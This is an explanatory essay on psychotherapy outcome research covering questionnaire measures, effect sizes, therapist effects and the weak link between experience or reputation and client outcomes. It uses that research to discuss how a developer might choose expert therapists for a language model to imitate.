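# What psychotherapy outcome research implies about training AI to imitate expert therapists

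## What copying expert therapists would mean, and how therapy is measured

Psychotherapy is the treatment of psychological distress, such as depression or anxiety, mainly through conversation with a trained practitioner. It has many schools. Cognitive behavioural therapists help clients test their beliefs and change their habits, psychodynamic therapists look for conflicts the client is unaware of, and person-centred counsellors rely largely on empathy and acceptance. Most schools have well-known practitioners whose books and recorded sessions trainees study.

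Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now hold a conversation of this sort. A developer who wants one to help people in distress might train it on transcripts of admired therapists so that it talks as they do. Copying admired practitioners would be sensible for many skills. Psychotherapy is a good place to check this approach, because researchers have spent decades measuring whether clients get better, and they have found that the therapists the profession admires do not always get better results than others.

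### Measuring whether a client got better

A client outcome is the change in a client's symptoms or functioning over treatment. To measure it, the client usually fills in the same short questionnaire at the start and at the end. One of the most common is the PHQ-9, which Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested on 6,000 patients. It lists nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. The patient rates how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 27, and scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 are the lower limits for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Mental health professionals who had not seen the scores also interviewed 580 of the patients. Of those they diagnosed with major depression, 88% had scored 10 or more, while 88% of the others had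 scored lower.

Suppose a woman starts therapy with three symptoms nearly every day and three more on over half the days, which gives her a score of 15. Eight sessions later she scores 7, so her outcome is an improvement of 8 points. That is a little better than average for an English public clinic. James, Saxon and Barkham (2024), in *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service*, followed 35 therapists in one such service, whose 930 clients in the first phase of the study went from an average of 14.7 to 8.6.

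Scores can vary from week to week without any real change, so English services count only a fall of 6 points or more as "reliable improvement". They also treat 10 as the threshold for a clinical case, as *Associations between psychological therapy outcomes for depression and incidence of dementia* sets out. The woman in the example meets both standards. A man whose score fell from 11 to 9 would have "recovered" without reliably improving, and one whose score fell from 24 to 14 would have reliably improved without recovering. National figures, which combine several questionnaires suited to different conditions, also vary considerably with the definition. In NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance March 2026* (2026), 68.7% of those who finished treatment had reliably improved. Among those who had started as clinical cases, 51.2% recovered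 and 48.4% met both standards.

Other researchers prefer the OQ-45, a 45-item questionnaire that covers relationships and social roles as well as symptoms. Total scores range from 0 to 180. Its threshold for reliable change is less settled. For the Dutch version, *The results of clinician-focused implementation strategies on uptake and outcomes* uses 14 points and *Disentangling the Therapist Effect* uses 18.

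These measurements all rely on what clients report about themselves. Some clients rush through the form, and some may exaggerate their distress at the start and play it down when they want to leave. *Psychotherapy Expertise Should Mean Superior Outcomes and Demonstrable Improvement Over Time* (Goodyear, Wampold and colleagues, 2017) grants these objections but asks what would be better. Therapists' own impressions seem much less accurate than the questionnaires. In an earlier study cited in the paper, therapists estimated that 91% of their clients were doing well, when the true figure was 40%, and they spotted only one of the 40 clients who ended therapy worse than they began.

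### Effect sizes and variance explained

People tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and some would have improved without therapy, so a fall in a client's score does not by itself show the effect of therapy. A randomised trial therefore assigns people at random to therapy or to a comparison group, such as a waiting list, and compares the two groups at the end.

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert the difference into a common unit, the effect size (written *d*, or *g* with a correction for small samples):

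effect size = (average score of the comparison group − average score of the therapy group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores around their average. If people on the waiting list end with an average of 12 points on the PHQ-9, people in therapy end with an average of 9, and the standard deviation is 6, the effect size is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated client is then better off than about 69% of untreated clients. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large (*Psychological treatment of perinatal depression*).

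Some studies also use "effect size" to mean a before-and-after change divided by a standard deviation. *Outcomes of telephone-delivered low-intensity cognitive behaviour therapy (LiCBT) to community dwelling Australians* reports an effect size of 1.03 for depression calculated this way, and compares it to moving from the 50th to the 85th percentile. This kind of effect size includes any improvement that would have happened without treatment, so it should not be compared with one from a randomised trial.

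Even among randomised trials, the measured effect of therapy depends heavily on how it is calculated. In *Standardized effect sizes are far from "Standardized"*, Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025) calculated the pooled effect of 443 depression trials with 48,221 participants in several accepted ways. For psychotherapy against control groups, the result ranged from 0.65 to 1.24. This is partly because a standardised effect size is the gain from treatment divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. If patients in two trials gain an average of 5 points from treatment, the effect size will be larger in the trial that recruited the more uniform group.

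Research on therapists mostly uses a different quantity, the percentage of variance explained. Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. James and colleagues found a total variance of 30.88 in client improvement in the English service, after adjusting for how severe clients' problems were at the start. Of this, 29.38 was among clients of the same therapist and 1.50 was between therapists. The therapist effect is the share between therapists, which was 1.50 ÷ 30.88, or 4.9%.

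Therapists' results differed noticeably, even though therapists explained only 4.9% of the variance in clients' improvement. Variance is in squared units, so the standard deviation between therapists is the square root of 1.50, or about 1.2. A therapist one standard deviation above the average therefore brought clients roughly 1.2 extra points of improvement. Average improvement ranged from 4.03 points for the least effective of the 35 therapists to 8.17 for the most effective. The 4.9% is a share of the differences in clients' improvement, not of the improvement itself. If every therapist cured every client, therapists would explain none of the variance, because their results would all be the same.

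### Three sources of a training signal

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that its output scores better on some measure. For a therapy model, the score can come from demonstrations, expert judgments or results.

In imitation training, the developer gives the model a recorded session up to some point, such as a client saying she could not face going to work again, and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the words the therapist said next. An hour of talk supplies thousands of words to learn from. The training ignores whether the client recovered, and it gives the therapist's clumsy questions the same weight as well-judged ones.

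To train a model on expert judgments, the developer has it write several replies to the same client, and an experienced therapist marks the best or scores each one. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model towards replies that earn higher scores. This can produce replies unlike any a demonstrator gave, but it only moves the model towards what the judges like. The judges' approval, like a user's satisfaction rating, is a proxy for the client's recovery and may or may not correlate with it.

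To train on results, the developer would let the model talk with clients for weeks and use the change in their questionnaire scores. This comes closest to what everyone wants, but it is slow. Clients in the English programme had 8.6 sessions on average in the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). A single number after that many sessions gives little indication of which remark helped. The scores are also noisy. Suppose two versions of a model differed by 1.2 points, the gap between an average therapist in James and colleagues' study and one a standard deviation better. If clients varied as much as those in the study, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need about 300 clients per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

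So the signal that is easiest to collect is the one furthest from recovery, and developers have an understandable reason to start with transcripts.

### Choosing whom to copy

Developers must choose exemplars, the therapists whose work the model will copy. They can choose them by reputation, by rated skill or by client outcomes. In University of Kansas' *Professor authors study examining idea that psychotherapy is a field without expertise* (2014), James Lichtenberg, a psychologist who has written on the problem, spoke of famous therapists with books to their name, and of others "who are good, but their patients don't tend to get better". The quoted remark makes sense if "good" refers to reputation or rated skill rather than client outcomes.

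Reputation is the most convenient way to identify expert therapists. *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* (Tracey, Wampold and colleagues, 2015) notes that researchers who study expert therapists often find them by asking peers for nominations, and that one published definition requires an expert to be nationally visible in the profession. Reputation also suits AI developers, because publishers film and sell the sessions of well-known therapists.

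To measure rated skill, trained observers score recordings for adherence (how closely the therapist follows the prescribed methods) and competence (how skilfully the therapist applies them). Goodyear and colleagues compare this to judging a runner on style instead of speed. Emil Zatopek won three gold medals at the 1952 Olympics even though he ran with his head lurching and his tongue out. Schools of therapy also disagree about what good work looks like, so a psychodynamic judge may be unimpressed by excellent cognitive behavioural work.

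Hill, Spiegel and colleagues (2017), in *Therapist Expertise in Psychotherapy Revisited*, still put performance first. They compare therapy to improvisation, in which a good practitioner drops a planned topic when the client needs something else, and they doubt that any single measure can capture this. Client outcomes are also among the most important of their eight criteria, which include reputation and the therapist's self-assessment. Goodyear and colleagues object that, with criteria this broad, almost anyone who stays in the field long enough could claim to be an expert.

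This dispute rests on a distinction that Tracey and colleagues take from two of their critics, between coherence, which is agreement with a profession's own theory and practice, and correspondence, which is agreement with an outside reality. An astrologer can be highly expert by the standards of astrology without being able to predict anything. Tracey and colleagues argue that expertise in psychotherapy should be judged only by correspondence, with client outcomes as the outside reality. They seem to be right for the purpose of choosing which therapists an AI should copy. Hill and colleagues make a fair case that outcomes miss part of what a therapist does well, but a style that pleases supervisors is worth copying only if it also helps clients.

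Tracey and colleagues concede that choosing therapists by outcomes has its own problems. Experienced therapists often see harder cases, so a raw average can make a good therapist look mediocre, and there are few published norms for comparison. Which therapists look best can also depend on the outcome measured. *Disentangling the Therapist Effect* grouped therapists by symptom change, dropout and client satisfaction, and a therapist need not do equally well on all three. *Understanding the role of emotion and expertise in psychotherapy* cites research on more than 6,000 client outcomes in which about two-thirds of therapists had mixed records and only 15–20% had consistently good ones.

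Choosing which therapists to copy is separate from choosing the training signal. A developer could select therapists by their clients' outcomes and then train a model to imitate the therapists' transcripts. The outcomes would affect only the selection, and the model would still learn to reproduce everything those therapists said, helpful or not.

Developers face the same decisions in other fields, where they pay doctors, lawyers and teachers to write example answers and grade a model's attempts. In programming, a test can show within seconds that an expert's answer was wrong. It may take years to find out whether advice about a chronic illness or a child's schooling was good, and the adviser may never hear how it turned out. Hill and colleagues summarise an argument by the psychologist James Shanteau that expertise develops more easily where outcomes are predictable and feedback is good,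 as for airline pilots, than in fields such as psychiatry. If he is right, developers rely most on expert opinion in the fields where experts have had the least chance to correct it. Psychotherapy is one of those fields, but it has the unusual advantage of records. The English programme alone counted 674,683 completed courses of treatment in 2025–26.

### Four assumptions

For a model to gain from copying celebrated therapists in particular, four things need to be true:

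1. Therapists differ in how much their clients improve.
2. Developers can identify the most effective therapists, and fame is a guide to who they are.
3. What makes those therapists effective is visible in a transcript.
4. The same words work when a machine says them to another client.

These assumptions can fail separately, with different consequences. If all therapists were equally effective, copying any of them might still do some good, since ordinary therapy helps people, but there would be no reason to choose famous ones. The English service moved some way towards equal effectiveness after it introduced closer supervision and regular skills practice. The therapist effect fell from 4.9% to 1.8%, mostly because the weaker therapists improved, although the estimates are uncertain because there were only 35 therapists.

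It can also be hard to tell which therapists are more effective, even when real differences exist. In the first phase of the same study, the most effective therapist's clients improved twice as much as the least effective therapist's. But after allowing for chance, James and colleagues found that only two of the 35 therapists were clearly above average.

A transcript leaves out tone of voice, facial expression, the length of a silence, and the replies that the therapist considered and rejected. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026) argues that even a model given every word a patient has spoken has "nothing at stake in what happens next", and that therapy depends on that stake. This claim about what therapy is may be correct, but trials can measure directly whether a machine's clients improve.

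A therapist's credibility may also affect outcomes. *Therapist and treatment credibility in treatment outcomes*, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, found a correlation of 0.42 between clients' outcomes and how credible they found their therapist after the first session, equivalent to about 18% of the variance. This does not prove that credibility improves outcomes, because hopeful clients may both rate their therapists higher and recover more often. But if credibility does help, some of a celebrated therapist's results come from clients knowing the therapist's reputation, which a model would not acquire by training on transcripts.

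## Outcome records: how much therapists differ

Copying the best therapists makes sense only if some therapists are better than others. The best-known early evidence of such a difference is Ricks's 1974 comparison of two therapists who had treated emotionally disturbed adolescents. According to *A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019), 4 of one therapist's 15 patients developed schizophrenia as adults, compared with 11 of the other's 13. The first therapist, whom the adolescents called "supershrink", put in more effort, encouraged patients' independence, drew on help from outside the sessions and got on better with patients' parents. The other therapist became depressed and had little energy for the most disturbed patients.

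Researchers adopted the nickname, but the story is weak evidence that some therapists are much better than others. Supershrink may have had healthier patients to begin with, and anyone who compares enough pairs of therapists will find a pair with strikingly different results. To learn how much therapists differ in general, researchers need data on many therapists with many clients each, and a way to separate the therapist's contribution from luck.

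### Separating the therapist from chance

Even if all the therapists in a clinic were equally effective, their clients' average improvement would differ, because clients vary a great deal and each therapist sees only some of them. With 10 clients per therapist, chance alone would make therapists appear to explain nearly 10% of the variance in outcomes. Wampold and Brown (2005), in *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists*, point out that some earlier calculations counted these chance differences as therapist effects. Those calculations overestimated the therapist's share, especially in clinical trials, where each therapist usually treats few people.

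The standard remedy is a multilevel model, which groups clients under their therapists and splits each client's improvement into parts:

improvement = overall average + adjustment for the client's starting point + therapist's contribution + everything else

The adjustment covers whatever the clinic recorded about the client at the start, such as symptom scores, age and employment. Each therapist's contribution is the same for all their clients. "Everything else" differs from client to client, and includes luck, life events and errors in the questionnaire. The model estimates how much therapists' averages would vary because of "everything else" alone, and attributes any extra variation to the therapists. The therapist effect is the variance attributed to therapists divided by the total variance.

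In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016) applied this to 4,034 clients of 61 therapists in an English public service and found a therapist effect of 5.8% for improvement on the PHQ-9.

The therapist effect is also the correlation between the outcomes of two clients who see the same therapist. A correlation of 5.8% is so low that knowing a therapist's last client recovered barely helps predict how the next one will do. Differences between therapists only become visible over many clients.

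### Estimates since 1991

Crits-Christoph and colleagues (1991) made the first summary estimate in *Meta‐Analysis of Therapist Effects in Psychotherapy Outcome Studies*. They reanalysed 15 studies containing 27 treatment groups and found that therapists explained an average of 8.6% of the variance in outcomes, ranging from zero to nearly half in individual groups. Baldwin and Imel (2013) pooled 46 studies and found an average of about 5%, with 3% in clinical trials and 7% in routine care. Most of these studies were small, and half had nine therapists or fewer.

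Johns and colleagues then reviewed 20 studies from 2012 to 2016. The weighted average therapist effect was again 5%, with estimates ranging from 0.2% to 29%. Studies with more therapists tended to find smaller effects, which suggests that some of the large estimates were due to chance. The 29% came from a trial with 10 therapists, and the effect vanished when the researchers left one of them out. Wampold and Brown also found an effect of about 5% among 581 therapists and 6,146 clients of an American managed care company. That seems a fair figure for ordinary outpatient therapy, and the higher early estimates were probably partly due to small samples.

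It is less clear why trials and routine care should differ. Trials select, train and closely supervise their therapists, and often give them a manual to follow, which could make the therapists more alike. But therapists differed more, on average, in the three trials in Johns and colleagues' review than in the routine studies, so the pattern is not consistent.

In *Mapping the relation between trials methodology and practice-based evidence*, Barkham, Saxon and colleagues (2025) compared therapist effects in a trial and in routine practice within the same English service. For the trial's clients, measured from first session to last, the therapist effect was 3.9%. For all the clients those same therapists saw, in the trial or outside it, the effect was 3.8%. It rose to 6.2% when the researchers added the service's other therapists, for a total of 110 therapists and 6,258 clients. This suggests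 that therapists in trials differ less mainly because of who joins, and less because of trial conditions. Twelve months after clients entered the trial, the therapist effect was below 0.1%, which raises doubt about whether an effective therapist's advantage lasts. With 267 clients spread over 42 therapists, that result could easily be chance, but few studies have checked.

Of the 61 therapists in Saxon and colleagues' data, 8 were clearly above average, 10 were clearly below, and the other 43 were statistically indistinguishable from average. Clients of the above-average therapists improved by 9.9 points on the PHQ-9 and 64% of them recovered, compared with 4.2 points and 26% for clients of the below-average therapists. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, clients of the top three therapists in an earlier study, "Waiting for supershrink", could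 expect to feel dramatically better within weeks, while clients of the bottom three could expect to feel the same or worse after three times as much treatment. Comparisons like these exaggerate the differences between therapists, because researchers use the same results to pick the best and worst therapists and to compare them. A therapist who was lucky during the study is more likely to land in the top group.

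### Harder cases, longer treatment, looser methods

Therapists seem to differ most with the clients who are hardest to help. Johns and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which the therapist effect rose from 1% to 10% as clients' initial problems became more severe. Their own weighted average was 2.4% in university counselling centres, where problems are often milder, and between 12.5% and 15%, depending on the weighting, in two small studies of specialist services. This fits Ricks's account, in which the two therapists diverged most with the sickest adolescents. *Therapist-Level Moderators of Patient-Therapist Match Effectiveness in Community Psychotherapy* mentions that in a trial that matched clients to therapists with good records on their particular problems, clients with more severe problems gained more from the match.

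The therapist effect was also larger for clients who attended more sessions. Saxon and colleagues' 5.8% applies to a client who attended seven sessions, the average. The effect was 2% for clients who attended two sessions and around 40% for those who attended twenty, though the 40% is uncertain because only 4% of clients had more than 16 sessions. Part of the increase may also reflect severity rather than a therapist's influence building steadily over time. Therapists in this service had to agree extra sessions with a supervisor, so the clients who stayed longest were probably more complicated cases.

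Dropout complicates the comparison further. Saxon and colleagues found a therapist effect of 11.2% among clients who completed treatment, but detected no effect among those who dropped out, almost all of whom did poorly regardless of therapist. Keeping clients in treatment was therefore part of being effective, and 34% of the below-average therapists' clients dropped out, compared with 26% of the above-average therapists' clients.

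Therapists also vary more when the method gives them more freedom. Crits-Christoph and colleagues found smaller therapist effects where therapists followed a manual. A Dutch trial allows a more direct comparison, because it randomly assigned people with depression to either a tightly structured cognitive behavioural therapy or a flexible psychodynamic therapy. According to *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (2024), therapists explained 2–6% of the variance in the structured treatment and 10–16% in the flexible one, depending on the questionnaire. The gap was statistically significant only when clinicians rated the depression (16% against 2%). The therapists had seen about four clients each, and the two groups came from different professions, so standardisation may not be the whole reason.

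If these patterns hold, a developer who wants a chatbot for a few short conversations about mild low mood has little to gain from copying an exceptional therapist. The choice of therapist would matter more for long, open-ended work with severely distressed people, which is also the hardest and riskiest work to give to an AI.

### Therapists who work by message

Two studies from 2026 come closer to a chatbot's situation, because the therapists in them mostly worked remotely. *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression* (Feliciano, Staples and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,145 clients of 44 therapists at MindSpot, an Australian online clinic. Clients read five online lessons over eight weeks, and a therapist supported them each week by telephone or secure message. In earlier studies at the clinic, therapists spent an average of 111 minutes on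 each client over the whole treatment.

Differences between therapists accounted for 1.5% of the variance in anxiety and 1.4% in depression. The most effective therapist's clients reduced their depression scores by 42.9%, and the least effective therapist's by 39.4%. Therapists differed somewhat more in how many clients finished the lessons (from 47% to 71%) than in how much clients improved. Even the small effect on symptoms is uncertain, because about a third of clients did not fill in the final questionnaire and the researchers statistically estimated the missing scores. When they repeated the analysis without these estimates, they no longer found any difference between therapists in how fast symptoms changed, although small differences remained in how many clients halved their symptoms.

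In the other study, therapists and clients communicated almost entirely in writing. Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2026), in *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention*, reanalysed three German trials of an online programme for depression, with 4,589 clients. After each module, therapists wrote feedback by adapting prepared blocks of text to the client. Differences between therapists explained only 0.2% to 0.7% of the variance in symptom change. Between two of these therapists picked at random, clients' expected results typically differ by 0.1 to 0.3 points on the PHQ-9. The same calculation with Saxon and colleagues' figures, from therapy in an ordinary clinic, gives about 1.4 points.

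Some of the German therapists habitually wrote much longer messages than others. Clients who received longer messages were less likely to quit, though this may be because engaged clients gave their therapists more to respond to. Message length had no clear relation to how much symptoms improved.

In both programmes the lessons delivered most of the therapy, and the therapists had the same training and supervision, so the small differences between therapists don't show that their written words hardly matter. *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions* reports similarly small effects, from 0% to 1.3%, for brief, structured help in English primary care, so the structure may be more important than the medium. These studies give little reason to search for outstanding writers of feedback for a chatbot that only supports people through a fixed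 course, but a chatbot that conducts the whole conversation would have much more room to do well or badly.

### How far to trust a therapist's record

A developer who wants to copy the better therapists has to identify them from their outcome records, and a short calculation shows how informative those records are. If client outcomes are measured in units of their standard deviation, their total variance is 1. Assuming a therapist effect of 5%, therapists' true averages have a variance of 0.05 and a standard deviation of √0.05, or about 0.22 units. The remaining variance of 0.95 is between clients of the same therapist.

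The average over *n* clients evens out some of that variation and leaves 0.95 ÷ *n*. So the averages that appear in the records have a variance of 0.05 + 0.95 ÷ *n*, of which only the 0.05 reflects real differences between therapists. The real share is the reliability of the record:

reliability = 0.05*n* ÷ (1 + 0.05(*n* − 1))

Reliability also shows how much of a therapist's apparent lead to believe. Suppose a therapist's clients improve by 2 points more on the PHQ-9 than other therapists' clients do:

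| Clients on record | Reliability | Likely real lead behind an apparent lead of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.7 points |
| 27 | 0.59 | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 0.84 | 1.7 points |

The rest of the lead is luck, and it should disappear when the therapist sees new clients. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens whenever someone selects the best performers on an imperfect measure, because those performers tend to have been lucky as well as good.

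In *Identifying Highly Effective Psychotherapists in a Managed Care Environment*, Brown, Lambert and colleagues (2005) used records of 10,812 patients treated by 281 therapists. The records came from an American company that managed insured mental health care. For each patient, they predicted a final questionnaire score from the starting score, age, sex and diagnosis, and measured how much better the patient did than predicted. They ranked the therapists on patients who had started treatment between 1999 and 2002, an average of 26.5 per therapist, and labelled the top quarter "highly effective". They then checked how the same therapists did with new patients in 2003 and the first half of 2004.

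The top quarter of therapists led the others by 5.9 points in the first period and by 2.8 points in the second, with new patients. The drop looks even steeper without the adjustments. The top group's patients changed more than three times as much as other patients in the first period and about 53% more in the second.

The formula predicts most of this drop. With 26.5 patients per therapist and a therapist effect of 5%, the reliability is 0.58, so about 3.4 of the 5.9 points should have remained. The actual figure of 2.8 fits a therapist effect nearer 3%. This is only weak evidence for the lower figure, because the formula assumes that all therapists had the same number of patients and that each stayed as effective over the years, and neither is likely to be exactly true. More importantly, about half the lead remained. Records like these do identify better therapists, but anyone who relied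 on the first-period figures would expect about twice the benefit they would get.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much a developer could gain by choosing therapists this way. If therapists' true averages follow a bell curve and each therapist has 27 clients on record, the therapists in the top tenth of the ranking are really about 0.3 standard deviations better than average, or roughly 1.8 points on the PHQ-9. With 100 clients each, they are about 0.36 better. A model that reproduced everything that made those therapists effective would therefore beat an equally faithful copy of average therapists by about a third of a standard deviation. That gain would be worth having, but it is smaller than the effect of therapy itself, which Harrer and colleagues put at 0.65 to 1.24 depending on the method of calculation, so a developer would get most of the benefit of copying a good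 therapist by copying a competent one.

It takes more data to identify the good therapists when therapists differ less. If the therapist effect is 1.5%, as in the Australian online clinic, a therapist's record needs about 93 clients to be as reliable as a record of 27 clients where the effect is 5%.

### Whether the clients explain the difference

All these calculations assume that therapists cause the therapist-level variance, but in most of the records nobody assigned clients to therapists at random. One therapist may work near a university and see young people with supportive families, while another sees people with chronic pain and debts. Both groups might score 15 on the PHQ-9 at the start, but the first would probably recover faster with any therapist.

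Researchers adjust for what they can measure. In Brown and colleagues' data, the starting score explained about 49% of the variance in final scores, and diagnosis, age and sex together added only 2%. The company did not know about patients' debts, marriages or motivation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that without random assignment they cannot rule out such differences. They also could not rule out that some therapists sent in questionnaires mainly from patients who were doing well.

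Testing therapists on new patients removes the effect of luck, which changes from one period to the next, but it does not solve this problem. A therapist who receives easier referrals every year will still look better every year, and so will one who always withholds bad results.

Some researchers go further and regard therapist effects as largely a product of faulty methods. *The Role of Practitioner Resilience and Mindfulness in Effective Practice* replies that the effects may be real but appear only under certain conditions, which fits the findings on severity and structure. Randomly assigning clients to therapists would help settle this, but the few trials that did so have been too small. In Johns and colleagues' review, one such trial compared just three nurses and found no difference between them. Another produced the 29% figure, which depended on a single therapist.

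The two online programmes came fairly close to random assignment. Staff at the Australian clinic gave clients to whichever therapist had room, and the German trials assigned them in order of arrival. Therapist effects in these studies were also among the smallest. This could be because much of the usual 5% comes from some therapists having easier caseloads than others, but it could equally be because structured lessons leave therapists little room to differ. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations, so for now 5% is better read as a generous estimate of what therapists themselves contribute in routine care.

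### Therapists who do better with one treatment

A therapist may also be good at some kinds of work and ordinary at others, which a single average hides. *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy* (Coyne, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 therapists who had each given both cognitive behavioural and psychodynamic therapy for depression. The data came from five trials that had randomly assigned 492 patients to one treatment or the other.

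On average the two treatments worked about equally well, and differences between therapists explained 4.8% of the variance in depression at the end of treatment. For 16 of the 30 therapists, results with the two treatments differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. The other 14 did better with one treatment by 0.21 to 0.65 standard deviations, and 11 of them did better with cognitive behavioural therapy. The largest of these differences are bigger than the gap between an average therapist and one in the top tenth.

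The evidence is still limited. With 492 patients among 30 therapists, each therapist treated about eight people with each method, and the trials did not randomly assign patients to therapists. The same research team ran three of the five trials. If the finding holds up, a developer should choose therapists separately for each kind of therapy, because someone with an excellent overall record may not be a good model for every treatment they use. This makes the choice harder because it leaves fewer clients per treatment to judge each therapist by. If a therapist's 27 clients are split evenly between two treatments, the record for each treatment has a reliability of only about 0.42.

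## Whether experience, reputation or self-assessment identifies effective therapists

Few therapists have outcome records covering dozens of clients, so a developer will often have to choose therapists for an AI to imitate using information that is easier to find, such as their years of practice, their own opinions of their results, or their reputation among colleagues. Large studies provide good evidence that experience does little to make therapists more effective. Hardly anyone has compared reputation with client outcomes, so it is unclear whether famous therapists get better results than others.

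### Years of practice

Most research on experience compares senior therapists with junior ones at a single point in time. Hill and colleagues cite two large such comparisons, covering 652 therapists in total, in which experience made no difference to client outcomes. But senior and junior therapists also differ in age, training and caseload, and any of these differences could hide a benefit of experience.

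*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by following the same therapists over time. It used 18 years of records from a large American university's counselling centre, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 clients. Clients filled in the OQ-45 before each session. The centre mostly gave new clients to whichever therapist had a free slot, so it did not steer harder cases towards experienced staff.

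Clients improved by 0.94 standard deviations on average. With each additional year a therapist worked at the centre, their clients' improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations, which Goldberg and colleagues translate into one fewer success among every 148 clients. Over ten years, this trend would remove about an eighth of the average improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly decline ran from 0.004 to 0.021, which rules out the possibility that therapists at this centre improved on average as they gained experience.

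The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for clients' initial distress, length of treatment, the therapist's caseload and the therapist's experience on joining. It also remained when they measured experience by number of clients instead of years.

Some therapists may still have improved. Goldberg and colleagues drew a separate trend line for each of the 170 therapists, and 67 of the lines (39%) sloped upwards. But half the therapists had 19 clients or fewer, and a line through so few results can easily slope upwards by chance. In the study's main statistical model, which allows for this, the standard deviation of therapists' true trends is about 0.017 a year. If those trends follow a bell curve, only about a quarter of the therapists were improving, and even one near the top of the curve would gain only about 0.2 standard deviations in a decade.

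The clients were mostly students in their early twenties, and differences between therapists explained only about 1% of the variance in outcomes, so experience could have had only a small effect. But many of the therapists were near the start of their careers, when people usually learn fastest, which makes the result more surprising. *Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer, Weyrich and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with routine records from a large German university outpatient clinic and again found largely no relation between experience and outcome.

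Experience does seem to help therapists keep their clients. In Goldberg and colleagues' data, the odds of a client leaving after one or two sessions fell about 2% with each year of the therapist's experience. Hill and colleagues cite a review in which 17% of experienced therapists' clients dropped out, compared with 27% of trainees'. They also describe a study of 114 trainees whose results improved slightly over a year, though only with less distressed clients. Early training may therefore be a partial exception to the general pattern.

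Smaller studies are much less informative. *The Role of Deliberate Practice* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) found that experience, age and qualifications did not significantly predict outcomes, although time spent working on specific skills did. The analysis covered only 17 therapists, so a correlation had to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

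*Expertise in Clinical Psychology* (Vollmer, Spada and colleagues, 2013) tested knowledge of clinical psychology, but not whether people who knew more also helped their clients more. German trainees answered 83% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and therapists with more than ten years in practice answered 68% correctly. This is weak evidence that knowledge fades, because the test had only four questions, each group had only 15 people, and the experienced therapists had trained before Germany introduced its present certified programme.

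### Why practice teaches so little

Thousands of hours with clients seem to teach therapists little, and one explanation builds on James Shanteau's comparison of professions. Rønnestad (2016) reports in *Is Expertise in Psychotherapy a Useful Construct?* that Shanteau found good performance among astronomers, chess masters, physicists and grain inspectors. These people work with fairly constant material and face the same situations repeatedly. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed for years about expert intuition, similarly argued that people develop reliable intuitions only if their surroundings are regular enough to predict and they get enough feedback to learn the regularities.

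Both conditions are necessary because learning from experience means connecting an action with its result. A chess player who leaves a bishop undefended loses it on the next move. A therapist who challenges a client's belief in the third session may see the client recover by the tenth, but by then the client may also have found a job, started medication or made up with a sister. If one of those caused the recovery, the therapist may still credit the challenge and use it on people it doesn't help.

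A therapist working alone could not solve this by keeping careful records. To detect a modest difference between two ways of working, the therapist would need about 300 clients for each, as would a developer comparing two versions of a model. The busiest therapist in Goldberg and colleagues' study saw 360 clients in all.

Therapists also get little feedback. Tracey and colleagues point out that most therapists never learn how former clients are doing a year later and have no way to compare their results with those of other therapists. Tracey and colleagues think therapists need both kinds of information, along with a habit of looking for evidence that they are wrong. They don't claim that feedback is enough, and in Goldberg and colleagues' study, therapists at the university centre did not improve on average even though they could see their clients' scores at any time.

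The therapists did get slightly better at keeping clients past the second session. This fits the theory, because therapists find out quickly and clearly when a client stops coming. But other explanations are possible. For example, therapists who lost many clients may have left the centre sooner, although the analysis did not test this.

Rønnestad, a psychotherapy researcher, rejects the comparison with grain inspectors because he thinks Shanteau's conditions describe how people deal with objects, while therapy is a changing relationship between two people who both interpret what is happening. He is probably right that no two sessions are alike. But that should make therapy harder to learn from experience, so his objection gives little reason to treat years of practice as a sign of skill.

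### What therapists think of their own results

Goldberg and colleagues cite a 20-year survey of more than 4,000 therapists in several countries, most of whom felt they had developed as therapists over their careers. Those with 15 or more years in practice were more likely to feel effective than those with less experience.

Therapists also rate themselves highly compared with their peers. *Therapist Perceptions of Their Own Measurement-Based, Problem-Specific Effectiveness* (Constantino, Boswell and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2012 survey by Walfish and colleagues in which 91.6% of therapists placed themselves in the top quarter for effectiveness and all placed themselves in the top half. Most of those who chose the top quarter must have been wrong, unless the survey happened to reach an exceptional group. But Walfish and colleagues had no outcome data, so they could not tell whether the more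 confident therapists were more effective than the less confident ones. If they were, a developer could still use self-assessment to rank therapists.

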